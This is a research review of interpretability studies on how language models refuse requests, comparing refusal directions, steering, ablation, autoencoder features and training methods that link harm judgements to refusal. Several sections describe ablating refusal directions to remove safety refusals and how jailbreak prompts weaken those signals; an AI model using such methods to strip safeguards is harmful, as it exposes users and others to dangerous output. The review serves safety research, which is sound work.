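Studies disagree about how much of the refusal mechanism already exists in base models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* reports that harmful prompts activate the chat model's refusal direction in the base model too, which suggests that later training repurposes an existing representation. But *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that a direction computed from the base model is a poor substitute for the chat model's own. Adding the chat model's direction to Gemma-2-9B raised refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to 75%, while adding the base model's direction raised them only to 9%.

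These findings are compatible if the base model already distinguishes harmful from harmless text along a direction that overlaps with the later refusal direction. A dictionary trained on the base model would then capture harm better than it captures the decision to refuse. The search could still return 20 features for each category, but some in the refusal group might only approximate something the dictionary lacks. Yeo and colleagues recommend autoencoders trained on chat models for future work. Repeating the split between shared and specific features with those autoencoders would show how much the split depends on the dictionary.

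## Interventions on a separate direction for each kind of refusal

Yeo and colleagues studied only harmful requests, but models also decline requests that are too vague to answer or that need abilities they lack, such as transcribing a recording that isn't attached. A direction extracted from one kind of refusal should control the other kinds too if one mechanism produces them all, but only its own kind if each has a separate mechanism.

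### Eleven directions compared

Joad and colleagues tested this with 11 sets of prompts. Six came from the safety categories of SORRY-Bench, CoCoNot and WildGuardMix, and four from CoCoNot's other categories (humanizing, incomplete, indeterminate and unsupported requests). The last, from XSTest, gives another safety direction because the prompts on its "should refuse" side are unsafe, although they call it the over-refusal set. They computed each direction from 32 prompts that a model should decline and 32 harmless ones, in the chat versions of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B.

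In Gemma, the only model with a reported comparison, directions for different refusal categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Repeating the procedure with new prompts from the same category gave similarities of about 0.96 to 0.99, so sampling error doesn't explain the differences. The safety directions formed one cluster and the four other CoCoNot directions formed another.

It is hard to say whether 0.5 is high or low. Two random directions in Gemma's 3,584-dimensional activation space would have a similarity close to 0. But ten of the 11 directions also share an ingredient, because they all subtract an average from the same pool of harmless prompts. Let a and b be the average activations for two kinds of refused prompts and h the harmless average, all measured from a common centre. If the three are perpendicular and equally long, then

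cos(a − h, b − h) = (h·h) / (√2‖h‖ × √2‖h‖) = 0.5.

Two kinds of refusal with nothing in common could therefore score 0.5. Borrowing the harmless prompts from another dataset also seems to raise the similarity. The SORRY-Bench directions, which use borrowed prompts, had similarities of 0.33 to 0.67 with the four non-safety directions, compared with −0.06 to 0.31 for the WildGuardMix and XSTest directions, which don't. So the angles alone can't show how many mechanisms there are.

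### Steering changes the wording more than the rate

Joad and colleagues compared the directions' effects on 200 test prompts, 50 in each of four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, harmless and refused, and harmless and answered. Without steering, a model should therefore refuse half of the harmful prompts and half of the harmless ones.

With steering, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the harmless ones, whichever direction the researchers added. Llama and Qwen behaved similarly, except with the direction from incomplete requests, which raised Llama's rates only to 65% and 70% and left Qwen's at about half. They compare steering to a single control knob that makes the model refuse more of everything.

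A model that refuses everything can't reveal differences between directions, though. At a lower strength, the four non-safety directions made Gemma refuse 38% to 40% of the harmless prompts, compared with 56% to 82% for the safety directions. The appendix acknowledges that the directions remain distinguishable at moderate strengths. (Its figures also don't fit the stated starting point, since at the lowest strength Gemma refused only 20% to 29% of the harmless prompts, not half. It is safer to compare the directions with each other than with the unsteered model.)

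The reasons the models gave differed more. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, a model steered along the humanizing direction replied that it was an AI and not a person, and when steered along the direction from incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand. A language model classified the reasons in 25 replies per direction. In Gemma, all the replies under the humanizing and unsupported directions cited the model's limitations, while all those under three of the safety directions cited safety. The pattern was weaker in the other models. Under the humanizing direction, Qwen's refusals mostly cited safety, and safety was also the most common reason in Llama's, at 48%.

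### Why ablation gives a different picture

To test ablation, the researchers pooled prompts of all 11 kinds that each model normally refused and counted how many it no longer refused with a direction ablated. The table shows results for some of the single-category directions and for several attempts at a general one.

| Source of the direction | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix safety prompts | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
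| Humanizing requests | 1.3% | 19.5% | 0.4% |
| SORRY-Bench crimes and torts | 48.3% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| XSTest | 73.5% | 32.9% | 4.0% |
| "Mixed-source" direction in the main text | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |
| Three prompts from each of 11 sets, average of five draws | 35.0% | 37.9% | 45.8% |
| WildGuardMix prompts chosen by the dataset's refusal labels | 87.1% | 60.5% | 75.8% |
| Short questions with clear refusals, average of five draws | 51.4% | 65.5% | 78.9% |

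Most single-category directions did little, while the mixed-source direction removed most refusals. Joad and colleagues take this as a sign of a shared component that no single category captures well. According to the main text, the mixed-source direction samples prompts evenly from all 11 sets, but the appendix contradicts this. The 87.1% for Qwen belongs to a direction built only from WildGuardMix. The figures for Llama and Gemma are the best of five draws of short questions that the model clearly refused. Directions that did sample evenly averaged only 27% to 46%, depending on the model and on whether they used three or five prompts from each set. (The appendix also gives different figures for the XSTest direction, including 91.8% for Qwen.)

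The results still support a large shared component, since removing a single direction eliminated most refusals in all three models. But they don't show that finding it requires mixed sources, because WildGuardMix alone was enough.

The main text and the table also appear to conflict on safety refusals because they cover different experiments. In the main text, these refusals collapse when the researchers ablate "the safety-derived direction". They ablated one direction and tested each kind of refusal separately, and Gemma still refused 0% to 15% of the prompts in the safety and XSTest sets and 34% to 45% of the others. The table compares 11 directions on the pooled prompts and gives 1.8% for Gemma's WildGuardMix safety direction.

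The difference in test prompts can't explain the gap, because the WildGuardMix safety direction removed only 2.5% of Gemma's safety refusals in the pool. The two experiments must have used different safety directions. The first may have used the direction built from WildGuardMix prompts chosen by their labels, which removed 95.7% of safety refusals in the pool, but the paper doesn't say so. For Llama and Qwen, the first experiment doesn't measure a change, because it used prompts that Gemma had refused.

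Steering and ablation can also give different results when there is only one mechanism. Suppose refusal depends on a single direction s, and the extracted direction r has cosine similarity c with s. Adding αr moves the activation by αc along s. If the activation lies along s, ablating r removes only a fraction c² of its component along s. With c = 0.5, steering has half the effect along s that it would have if r matched s, which is still enough to cause refusal if α is large, but ablation removes only a quarter of the component. Single-category directions could therefore all cause refusals when added and have little effect when ablated, without each having its own mechanism.

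Another reason for caution is that the WildGuardMix safety direction failed on safety prompts. A direction that doesn't work on its own kind of refusal can't be used to test whether different kinds share a mechanism. A better test would be to find a direction that reliably removes each kind of refusal, then try each direction on the other kinds.

The best evidence of separate components is that even the effective directions left many non-safety refusals in place. In Gemma, the label-selected WildGuardMix direction removed 95.7% of safety refusals but only 25.0% of refusals in the four other categories. However, part of this gap may exist because the model had no other reply to give. For example, a model can't translate a missing document, and the WildGuard classifier often counts a request for clarification as a refusal.

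### A shared core of features

To explain why different directions have similar effects, Joad and colleagues turned to sparse autoencoders. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on harmful prompts that the model refused than on harmless ones it answered:

Δ = (share of refused prompts on which it is active) − (share of answered prompts on which it is active)

Averaging the directions of the ten highest-scoring features gave a new steering direction for each kind of refusal. As before, adding this direction usually raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. One exception suggests that a single mechanism does not control both. When Llama was steered strongly with features from the crimes and torts prompts, it refused 98% of the harmless prompts but only 59% of the harmful ones.

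They then compared the 1,000 highest-scoring features for each of the 11 sets, out of 16,384 per layer in Gemma, and found a large group common to all the sets. Others appeared in only one or a few sets and matched particular subjects or styles of refusal, such as legal disclaimers. In this account, the 11 directions are different mixtures of largely the same features, so steering along any of them activates the shared features, while the less common ones affect the wording.

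The overlap among the 11 lists of 1,000 features is probably smaller than reported. The appendix gives 878 to 893 features common to all 11, depending on the layer, but its pairwise comparisons include two lists that share only 731 to 787, and the number common to all 11 can't be larger than that. An overlap of that size would still be far above chance, since two random lists of this length would share about 61 features. But lists of 1,000 may be too long for this comparison. If fewer than 1,000 features have positive scores, features tied at zero fill the remaining places, and a sorting program that always breaks ties the same way would put the same irrelevant features in every list.

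The meaning of the core features is also uncertain. One feature was labeled "missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data but "malware and doxxing requests" on prompts about crime. All the measurements come from the token just before the reply, where the core might represent an upcoming refusal rather than its cause. This fits the researchers' description of their interventions as tests of relevance, not mediation.

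### Refusing because the answer is unknown

Matched prompts allow a cleaner comparison between two kinds of refusal. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, wrote 213 sets of four prompts. In one example, all four ask how to find a phone number:

| | Model should refuse | Model should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A character in a novel | The Library of Congress |
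| Safety | A named resident of the user's apartment building | The building's management office |

They studied three chat models and a further-trained version of each. They kept only the prompt sets for which all six models refused the first column and answered the second. For each kind of refusal, knowledge and safety, they computed a direction by subtracting the average activation on the answered prompts from the average on the refused ones.

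At the layer where they were most alike, the two directions had cosine similarities of 0.70 to 0.79. Son and colleagues then split each direction into a part along the line halfway between them and a perpendicular remainder. The shared part had a length of 0.92 to 0.95 and the remainder 0.32 to 0.39. These numbers sound like additional evidence that the shared part dominates, but they follow from the similarity alone. If θ is the angle between the directions, the lengths are

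cos(θ/2) = √((1 + cos θ)/2) and sin(θ/2) = √((1 − cos θ)/2),

so a similarity of 0.75 always gives 0.94 and 0.35.

The matching isn't perfect, though. In the phone number example, both refused prompts name an individual and both answered ones name an institution, so the shared direction might partly represent that difference.

In the next test, a linear readout trained to distinguish refused from answered safety prompts classified 80% to 86% of the knowledge prompts correctly. A readout trained on the knowledge prompts was right on only 58% to 63% of the safety prompts, where guessing would give 50%. The asymmetry also appeared in two newer models, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and in 125 matched sets based on XSTest. The researchers suggest that safety refusals depend more heavily on the shared component.

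A less interesting explanation is that a readout trained on knowledge prompts could get most of them right by detecting invented names, which wouldn't help it classify safety prompts. The knowledge prompts were easier to classify, with about 95% accuracy for a readout trained on them, compared with 82% to 86% for one trained on safety prompts. A readout with the right direction can also be inaccurate if its threshold is wrong.

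Based on these and later results, Son and colleagues propose that a model first commits to refusing and then specifies why. The difference between the two kinds of refusal, measured along a direction taken from the final layer, stayed near zero until the last few layers and then grew sharply. In those layers, the shared direction favoured words such as "sorry", while the difference between the directions separated words such as "presently" from words such as "illegal" and "privacy".

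This is good evidence about when the model prepares the wording of its reason, but weaker evidence that the reason comes after the decision, because the remainders of 0.32 to 0.39 were already present in the first half of the network. A model would also have to recognise that a character is fictional, or that a neighbour is real, before refusing on those grounds.

Adding either direction generally made the further-trained models refuse more of the prompts they had answered, with the largest effect in Llama and the smallest in Gemma. But the researchers never ablated the direction for one kind of refusal to see whether the other kind stopped. The asymmetry therefore shows only what a readout can recognise and doesn't establish what the model needs in order to refuse.

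### Refusals of harmless requests

As another test, a researcher can compute a refusal direction from harmless prompts alone, by comparing those the model refuses with those it answers. These two groups differ much less in harmfulness than the groups used to compute the usual refusal direction. If the usual direction represented only refusal, the two directions should be close.

The direction for over-refusal differs from the direction for refusing harmful requests. Joad and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.10 between them in Gemma. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* reports 0.41 at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using requests to translate or analyse alarming text. The over-refusal directions also differed between tasks, and ablating the usual refusal direction reduced refusals of harmful requests more than over-refusals. Some of these differences may reflect the datasets, since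 a readout could distinguish the two types of refusal from the first layer, probably by the wording of the requests.

A model may also refuse a harmless request because an instruction tells it to refuse everything. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, compared such refusals with ordinary safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. To find how many dimensions an intervention needs, they built subspaces of one to five dimensions from differences between pairs of texts. If a behaviour needs t dimensions, control should improve as the subspace grows to t dimensions and then level off.

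One dimension was nearly enough to both cause and remove safety refusals. The same subspaces didn't fully control instructed refusals, and even five-dimensional subspaces built for general refusals didn't do so reliably. In Qwen, ablating three or more dimensions also started to make the replies incoherent.

The contrast is informative, but the two sets of subspaces aren't equivalent, because Wang and colleagues extracted the safety subspaces from prompts alone and the general ones from prompts followed by a finished refusal or answer. The general subspaces may therefore capture features of a finished refusal rather than what makes the model begin one. Five dimensions might do better if they were also extracted from prompts alone.

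### Concept cones and independent directions

Several directions may also control the same kind of refusal. Wang and colleagues found that three extraction methods gave distinct directions that controlled safety refusals about equally well. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) reports that several perpendicular directions predict refusal, but this doesn't show that they cause it.

The most developed case for several mechanisms comes from Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. Instead of subtracting averages, they used gradients to search for directions that cause refusals when added, remove them when ablated, and leave replies to harmless prompts largely unchanged under ablation. They then looked for whole regions of such directions, called concept cones. A cone with perpendicular basis directions b₁, …, b_N contains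 every mixture

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λ_N b_N, where no λ is negative and at least one is positive.

Every direction in the cone should control refusal. The researchers tested this by sampling 256 directions from each cone, and found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tried. The weakest sampled directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

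A single mechanism can produce a cone of refusal directions. Suppose b₁ and b₂ are perpendicular unit vectors in the cone, but only the direction s = (b₁ + b₂)/√2 affects refusal. Adding either vector increases the component along s. If the activation lies along s, ablating either one halves that component, which may be enough to prevent a refusal. Both vectors would then control refusal through the same mechanism.

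Perpendicular directions can also interact in later layers. Suppose an activation has components of 2 along r and 4 along a perpendicular direction v, and the next layer adds half of the v component to r. The r component normally becomes 4, but it stays at 2 if a researcher ablates v first. Wollschläger and colleagues found such an interaction between the usual refusal direction and a perpendicular one from their search. Ablating either reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers.

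They therefore introduced a stricter condition, representational independence, which two directions meet if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. By adding this condition to their search, they found several directions that were approximately independent of the usual one and of each other. Ablating any one of them removed more refusals than ablating a random direction, though the later ones had less effect. In Gemma-2-2B, ablating more of them together removed more refusals, and ablating four or more removed more than ablating the usual direction alone. Ablating several ordinary refusal directions from different layers did not produce this improvement.

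This is the strongest evidence here for more than one route to refusal, because a direction that leaves the usual refusal direction unchanged is unlikely to depend on it for its effect. The routes might still join later. For example, independent judgements about violence and illegality could both feed into the same decision to refuse.

As with Yeo and colleagues' features, it is unclear how much these routes contribute to ordinary refusals, because the search selects directions only for their ability to control the reply. Wollschläger and colleagues did reduce the activation along one independent direction using text alone, but they had optimised the text to do so. They also acknowledge that all their searches used the same target replies, which may have limited how different the directions could be.

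### Narrower harm categories and two explanations

In a small exploratory project on Llama-2-7B-chat, researchers examined whether different kinds of harm have separate refusal directions. They wrote 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each of five categories. The weapons and cybercrime directions had a similarity of 0.63, and the self-harm, privacy and fraud directions had similarities of 0.71 to 0.79 with each other. Similarities between the two groups were only 0.32 to 0.37.

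A principal component analysis, which finds the main ways the directions vary, needed three components to explain 90% of the variance. The experimenters suggested that the first component, which explained about 57%, was a core refusal direction. Subtracting the average direction first, as this kind of analysis normally does, reproduces both percentages from the reported similarities. If the experimenters did this, the first component mainly represents the contrast between the two groups, not what all five categories share. With so few prompts and no ablations across categories, the project can suggest a grouping but can't show that each group has its own mechanism.

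The experimenters lean towards the view that refusal is a set of components that training has joined together, because the training data doesn't separate kinds of harm or distinguish being harmless from being helpful. They also consider that refusal may be a separate mechanism, which researchers can detach from the model's judgement of harm. These explanations overlap, since several judgements of harm could contribute to one decision to refuse. To tell them apart, researchers need to change what the model represents about harm while holding the decision to refuse fixed, and the reverse.

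## Experiments that separate judging harm from refusing

A model usually refuses requests it judges harmful, so an ordinary refusal can't show whether an intervention changed the model's judgment of harm or its tendency to refuse. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed a question to distinguish the two. A model should answer it one way if it finds the request harmful and the opposite way if it is merely inclined to produce the words of a refusal.

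### Two places in the prompt

Zhao and colleagues first needed one direction for harm and another for refusal. Researchers usually measure activations at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the markers that close the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues also measured them at the last token of the user's instruction, because they had noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less often when the closing markers are missing. This suggested that the refusal forms at the markers, and they wanted to know what the model already represents by the end of the instruction.

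To find out, they sorted prompts into four groups by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. Refused harmful prompts and answered harmless prompts served as reference groups. An activation h then gets a score that compares its similarity to the two group averages:

s(h) = cos(h, μ_refused harmful) − cos(h, μ_answered harmless)

The informative prompts are those the model got wrong, because harm and refusal predict opposite scores for them. The last two columns show the general trend.

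| Prompt | Score if the token encodes harm | Score if the token encodes refusal | Instruction's last token | Prompt's last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful but answered | Positive | Negative | Positive | Negative |
| Harmless but refused | Negative | Positive | Negative | Positive |

Alarming words probably don't explain the result at the instruction's last token. Models often refuse harmless prompts because of such words, yet these prompts still fell on the harmless side. A shared style is harder to rule out. If the answered harmful prompts came from the same collections as the refused ones, the two groups would resemble each other in ways other than being harmful.

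Zhao and colleagues also tried the other markers and the tokens just before them. Only the instruction's last token sorted both groups of mistakes by harm in every model. This test could miss information about harm at the other tokens, because similarity to an average mostly reflects whatever varies most at a given token. A linear readout might still recover harm from the markers.

They also point out another explanation for the result at the prompt's last token. The activations there might still represent harm, but the model might have answered the harmful prompts and refused the harmless ones because it misjudged them. The correct sorting a few tokens earlier is evidence against this, but the model could have revised its judgement in between.

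The scores at the two places also differed for prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The refusal score was low overall, but the harm score stayed high for some kinds of prompt. Zhao and colleagues turned the harm score into a detector called Latent Guard. In Qwen2, it recognized 75% of harmful requests with persuasive wording, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. Every prompt in that comparison was harmful, so these figures don't measure false alarms, though Latent Guard also did particularly well on harmless prompts that the model had refused.

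### Steering along each direction

Zhao and colleagues defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless instructions at the instruction's last token. Adding either this direction or the refusal direction to the activations on harmless instructions made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse them. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

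The low similarity is weaker evidence of two concepts than it seems, because the directions come from different tokens, and a model could represent one concept with different directions at different tokens. Orion Reblitz-Richardson's measurements of GPT-OSS in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* show how much the choice of token matters. The similarity of 0.16 mentioned earlier compares harm at the instruction's last token with refusal at a later token. When both directions came from the instruction's last token, their similarity was 0.977, though this figure uses rescaled activations, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Reblitz-Richardson attributes the high value to overlap between the prompts used to compute the two directions, so it doesn't show that harm and refusal are the same concept either, and an experiment is needed to settle the question.

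### The reply inversion test

In the reply inversion test, the model reads a description of what a user wants and judges whether it could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it couldn't. This reverses the usual association, because in ordinary conversation "Certainly" typically opens a helpful reply and "No" opens a refusal.

Without steering, the model answers "No" about making a cake and "Certainly" about making a bomb. The table shows what each account of a direction predicts will happen when researchers add or subtract it.

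| Request | Intervention | If the direction represents harm | If it promotes refusal words | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly | No | Certainly |
| Cake | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |
| Bomb | Subtract harmfulness direction | No | Certainly | No |
| Bomb | Add refusal direction | Certainly | No | No |

The harmfulness direction behaves like a judgement of harm in both of its rows, and the refusal direction behaves like a push towards refusal words in both of its rows. The last row is the stronger evidence about the refusal direction, because there it changed the answer by making the model deny that a bomb could cause harm. A stronger sense of harm could hardly have that effect. The second row is weaker evidence, because a direction with no effect would also have left the answer at "No".

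The harmfulness direction turns "No" into "Certainly", but it also makes models refuse ordinary requests, so it does not simply make them more agreeable.

A more serious worry is that adding or subtracting the harmfulness direction may simply disturb the model. With only two permitted answers, any change large enough to scramble the model's judgement would switch some answers about cakes to "Certainly" and some about bombs to "No", which could imitate both results for the harmfulness direction. Testing a random direction of the same size would show how many answers change from disturbance alone. Another test would be to add the harmfulness direction to the bomb request. The answer should stay "Certainly" if the direction affects the model's judgement of harm, but should sometimes switch to "No" if it only scrambles that judgement.

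### Is answering "No" a refusal?

The researchers posted a summary of their work on LessWrong, a discussion forum, where a reader called jamies objected to how they counted refusals. In the steering experiments, the refusal rate was the share of replies containing a stock phrase such as "Sorry". In the inversion test, it was the share of "No" answers, but a model that answers "No" has answered the question. On this view, the refusal direction failed to produce a refusal in the inversion test, which might even undermine the claim that the direction mediates refusal.

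Jiachen Zhao, the lead author, confirmed that the rate in the inversion test was the rate of "No" answers. He described "refusal direction" as mainly a functional name. Steering along it elicits whichever words carry the meaning of refusal in context. He allowed that this may be shallower than a true refusal, and that it is an open question whether models represent declining to answer at all, beyond producing the words. The reader also asked what would happen without the instruction to choose between "Certainly" and "No". Zhao expected the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes still answer something like "No".

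The objection doesn't affect the result for the harmfulness direction, but it limits what the test shows about the refusal direction. The original work on the refusal direction, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, has the same limitation, because Arditi and colleagues also counted refusals by searching replies for stock phrases. They used Llama Guard 2 only to judge whether a reply was harmful.

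Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would make the test easier to interpret. The harmfulness direction should still change the model's choice. If the refusal direction only promotes refusal words, it should have little effect on the choice. If it represents a decision to decline, the model should stop choosing.

### The 2026 re-test

Reblitz-Richardson repeated the inversion test on newer models. Adding the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. An earlier attempt had found no effect, but only because of the size of the steering vector.

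The positive result in Llama also depended on the size of the steering vector. Reblitz-Richardson reran the test with two steering vectors of equal length, one along the harm direction and one along a random direction. The harm vector now flipped none of Llama's replies, and it pushed them towards calling requests safe. Reblitz-Richardson therefore bases the causal claim on Qwen alone.

This seriously weakens the general claim but doesn't refute the 2025 result. Zhao and colleagues tested Llama 2 and Llama 3, not Llama 3.1, and a direction can fail at one layer or strength and work at another. Even in Qwen, two thirds of the replies didn't flip. The direction may capture only part of what Qwen uses to judge harm, or many of the requests may have been too clearly harmless for the added vector to change its judgment.

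The same paper also removes refusal and tests whether the model can still make moral judgements. In OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the research institute Ai2, ablating the refusal direction lowered the refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed the model's moral judgement score by only 0.02. In Llama-3.1-8B, ablation lowered moral judgement accuracy from 75% to about 60%. General disruption is an unlikely explanation for this drop, because ablating random directions left accuracy at about 75%, while stronger ablation of the refusal direction reduced it further.

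Judging whether a scenario is right or wrong isn't quite the same as judging whether a request could cause harm. Still, Llama's result is hard to reconcile with a refusal direction that only selects words. It also suggests that two directions can have a low cosine similarity without being independent. At the token where Llama commits to its reply, the directions for refusing and for moral judgement had a cosine similarity of only 0.08, yet removing one impaired the other.

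### Differences between categories of harm

Zhao and colleagues also computed the harmfulness and refusal directions separately for different risk categories. They found that harmfulness directions may vary between categories, while refusal directions are more alike. This would fit a model that recognises fraud and violence in different ways but refuses both through the same mechanism. That pattern resembles the chain from specific to shared features that Yeo and colleagues proposed.

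Earlier measurements of refusal directions offer mixed support for this. Joad and colleagues found closely similar directions for safety refusals from CoCoNot and SORRY-Bench, though using the same harmless prompts for both probably increased the similarity. In the small project on Llama-2-7B-chat, the directions for weapons and for privacy violations were much less similar.

The choice of token may again explain part of the difference. Reblitz-Richardson estimated how many dimensions the activations effectively use at each place with the participation ratio,

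(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the variance along one principal component. If the variance is spread evenly over n dimensions, the ratio is n. At the marker where the model commits to its reply, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models. At tokens within the text, it was above 33 in all three models with a reported figure. Category directions have far fewer ways to differ in the narrower space, whatever they represent. At the instruction's last token, they can also pick up differences in topic, as Park and colleagues found for many of their category residuals.

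Harmfulness directions can differ from each other and still have much in common. *Death by a Thousand Directions* (2025) reports that the directions for many narrow kinds of harm span a low-rank subspace, meaning that a few dimensions account for most of them. Such directions can still be far apart. For example, three directions in a plane, at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, need only two dimensions, but the first and last have a cosine similarity of just 0.17. In the same paper, steering along the subspace's dominant direction nearly eliminated harmful output with little loss of usefulness, which suggests that the directions share a large component.

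*harmfulness directions in olmo*, a study of OLMo 3 7B, similarly finds that the subcategories of harm occupy a shared, structured space rather than converging on a single direction. It also warns that vocabulary and sentence structure can inflate a direction's score unless researchers test the direction on prompts from other sources.

Zhao and colleagues hypothesize that a shared route to refusal could help explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to accept unsafe requests in one area starts to behave unsafely in others. Such training might weaken the common refusal signal without changing the separate representations of harm. In support, they found that training models to accept harmful instructions barely changed the harm score at the instruction's last token. They also report on their project page that the refusal score barely changed, which is puzzling. If the models stopped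 refusing while their refusal score stayed the same, the score can't measure everything that causes refusal.

### Training a model to connect the two

If judging harm and refusing are separate, training could tie them together more tightly. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HARC*, after studying how models fail. Successful attempts to get around refusals weakened the harmfulness direction, the refusal direction or both before the reply began. So the model doesn't always represent these prompts as harmful, although Zhao and colleagues' examples might suggest that it does. Chua and colleagues also measured activations while the model was writing its reply. During the reply, the model represented the content as harmful even when it had not represented the prompt that way, but it carried on writing.

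HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) therefore trains the connection in both the prompt and the reply. Microsoft, which released versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B trained in this way, describes three parts to the training objective:

- A coupling term acts on how far the activations point along the harmfulness and refusal directions. It is a hinge loss, a type of penalty that applies only while a quantity p falls short of a target m, as in max(0, m − p).
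- A retention term penalises changes to the model's output on harmless prompts.
- A refusal term trains the model to produce refusal text in response to harmful prompts.

The training adds about 1% more parameters and does not change the original ones. Because the model's representations shift as it learns, the procedure periodically recomputes the two directions from contrasting sets of prompts.

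Chua and colleagues compared HARC with six other safety methods and report that it had the best overall balance of resistance to attack, general ability and usability. Over-refusal did not increase, which is some evidence that the harmfulness direction does not just track alarming words. If it did, tying refusals to it should have made the model refuse more harmless prompts. However, the retention term also discourages such refusals, so it may partly explain the result.

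The gain in safety is harder to attribute to the coupling, since the third term directly trains the model to refuse. Training with the second and third terms alone would show how much the coupling adds. Even a clear benefit would show only that a model can learn to refuse based on its harmfulness direction, not that the original model did so.

In *LLM-VA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the direction for deciding to answer was nearly perpendicular to the direction for judging a request safe. They aligned the two by calculating changes to the model's weights, without a training run. They argue that the separation causes a familiar trade-off, in which adjusting a model's willingness to answer reduces either unsafe answers or over-refusals but increases the other.

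The separation between judging harm and refusing may come partly from the wording of the training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* divides the refusals used in safety training into a stock statement of refusal and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. Training on the explanations alone reduced refusals of harmless requests and kept safety at a comparable level. The researchers argue that the stock statements encourage a model to rely on superficial cues. That explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' view that the refusal signal is shallow, although the experiment changed the training data and not the model's internal directions.

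## Swapping activations between matched requests

Researchers who steer a model choose how much of a direction to add, and the result can depend heavily on that choice, as the re-test of reply inversion in Llama-3.1-8B showed. Interchange patching avoids the choice by copying values that the model computed on another request. In their bomb and cake example, Yeo and colleagues copy a whole activation, which can show where in the model a difference between two requests affects the refusal. Copying only part of it can also help show which difference matters.

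### How a partial swap works

The researcher alters the model's run on one request, the base, using activations from its run on another, the source. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used such swaps to study BERT, an early language model, and *Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a general definition. With a harmful request as the base and its harmless counterpart as the source, or the reverse, a partial swap takes four steps:

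1. Run the model on both requests and save the activations at a chosen place.
2. Run it on the base again, replace the whole activation with the source's, and record how far some measure of refusal moves. This is the full swap.
3. Repeat step 2, but replace only the part of the activation that lies in a chosen subspace, meaning a few directions and all their mixtures.
4. Divide the change in step 3 by the change in step 2.

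Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, write the activation in step 3 as

h' = h_base + PPᵀ(h_source − h_base),

where the columns of P are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the subspace. For a single direction v, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give the equivalent formula

h' = h_base + (h_source·v − h_base·v)v.

The component along v takes the source's value, and everything perpendicular to v stays as it was.

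Suppose an activation has two coordinates, (4, 4) on the harmful request and (2, 1) on the harmless one, and the refusal score is 0.1 times the first coordinate plus 0.2 times the second. The scores are 1.2 and 0.4, so the full swap lowers the score by 0.8. Swapping only the first coordinate gives (2, 4), which lowers the score by 0.2 to 1.0, so this coordinate transfers a quarter of the full effect. Ablating it instead gives (0, 4) and lowers the score by 0.4, twice as much, because the coordinate drops to zero, a value neither request produces, rather than to 2.

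The second coordinate transfers the other 0.75. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the full effect in this way if the network responds linearly to the change, which is approximately true for small changes. A part can transfer more than 1 if the rest of the activation pushes the output in the opposite direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that this often happens when researchers train a subspace to have a large effect. Makelov and colleagues showed that a partial swap can also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use.

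### The rank sweep in OLMo-3-7B

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* used partial swaps to test whether a model's refusals depend on its general representation of right and wrong or only on a narrower sign of harm. The main tests used OLMo-3-7B and pairs that Reblitz-Richardson calls request twins. In an illustrative pair, one request is for help with a plan to embezzle an employer's money, and the other is for help with a plan to manage it honestly.

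Reblitz-Richardson found the candidate subspace using separate texts, comparing morally loaded sentences (a shopper returns extra change) with neutral ones (a shopper counts change). The sentences came from three sources, each of which gave one direction, and the paper calls the span of these directions the moral subspace. Reblitz-Richardson built it without running any swaps, so training for a large effect could not have inflated the results.

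After each swap, Reblitz-Richardson measured how far the activation at the marker just before the reply moved along the refusal direction. A second measurement used a moral judgement direction, the average difference between activations that precede an approving judgement and those that precede a disapproving one. The first 23 pairs gave these results for refusal:

| Part transferred | Change along the refusal direction | Share of the full swap |
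|---|---|---|
| Everything | −0.083 | 100% |
| Moral subspace | −0.028 | 34% |
| Everything outside the moral subspace | −0.064 | 76% |
| A single harm direction | −0.026 | 31% |
| Moral subspace with the harm direction removed | −0.013 | 16% |
| Three random directions | −0.0005 | Under 1% |

The effects of swapping the moral subspace and swapping everything outside it add up to 110% of the full effect (95% interval: 91% to 135%), which is compatible with simple addition. Swapping the moral subspace clearly had more effect than swapping random directions, but most of the full effect came from outside the moral subspace.

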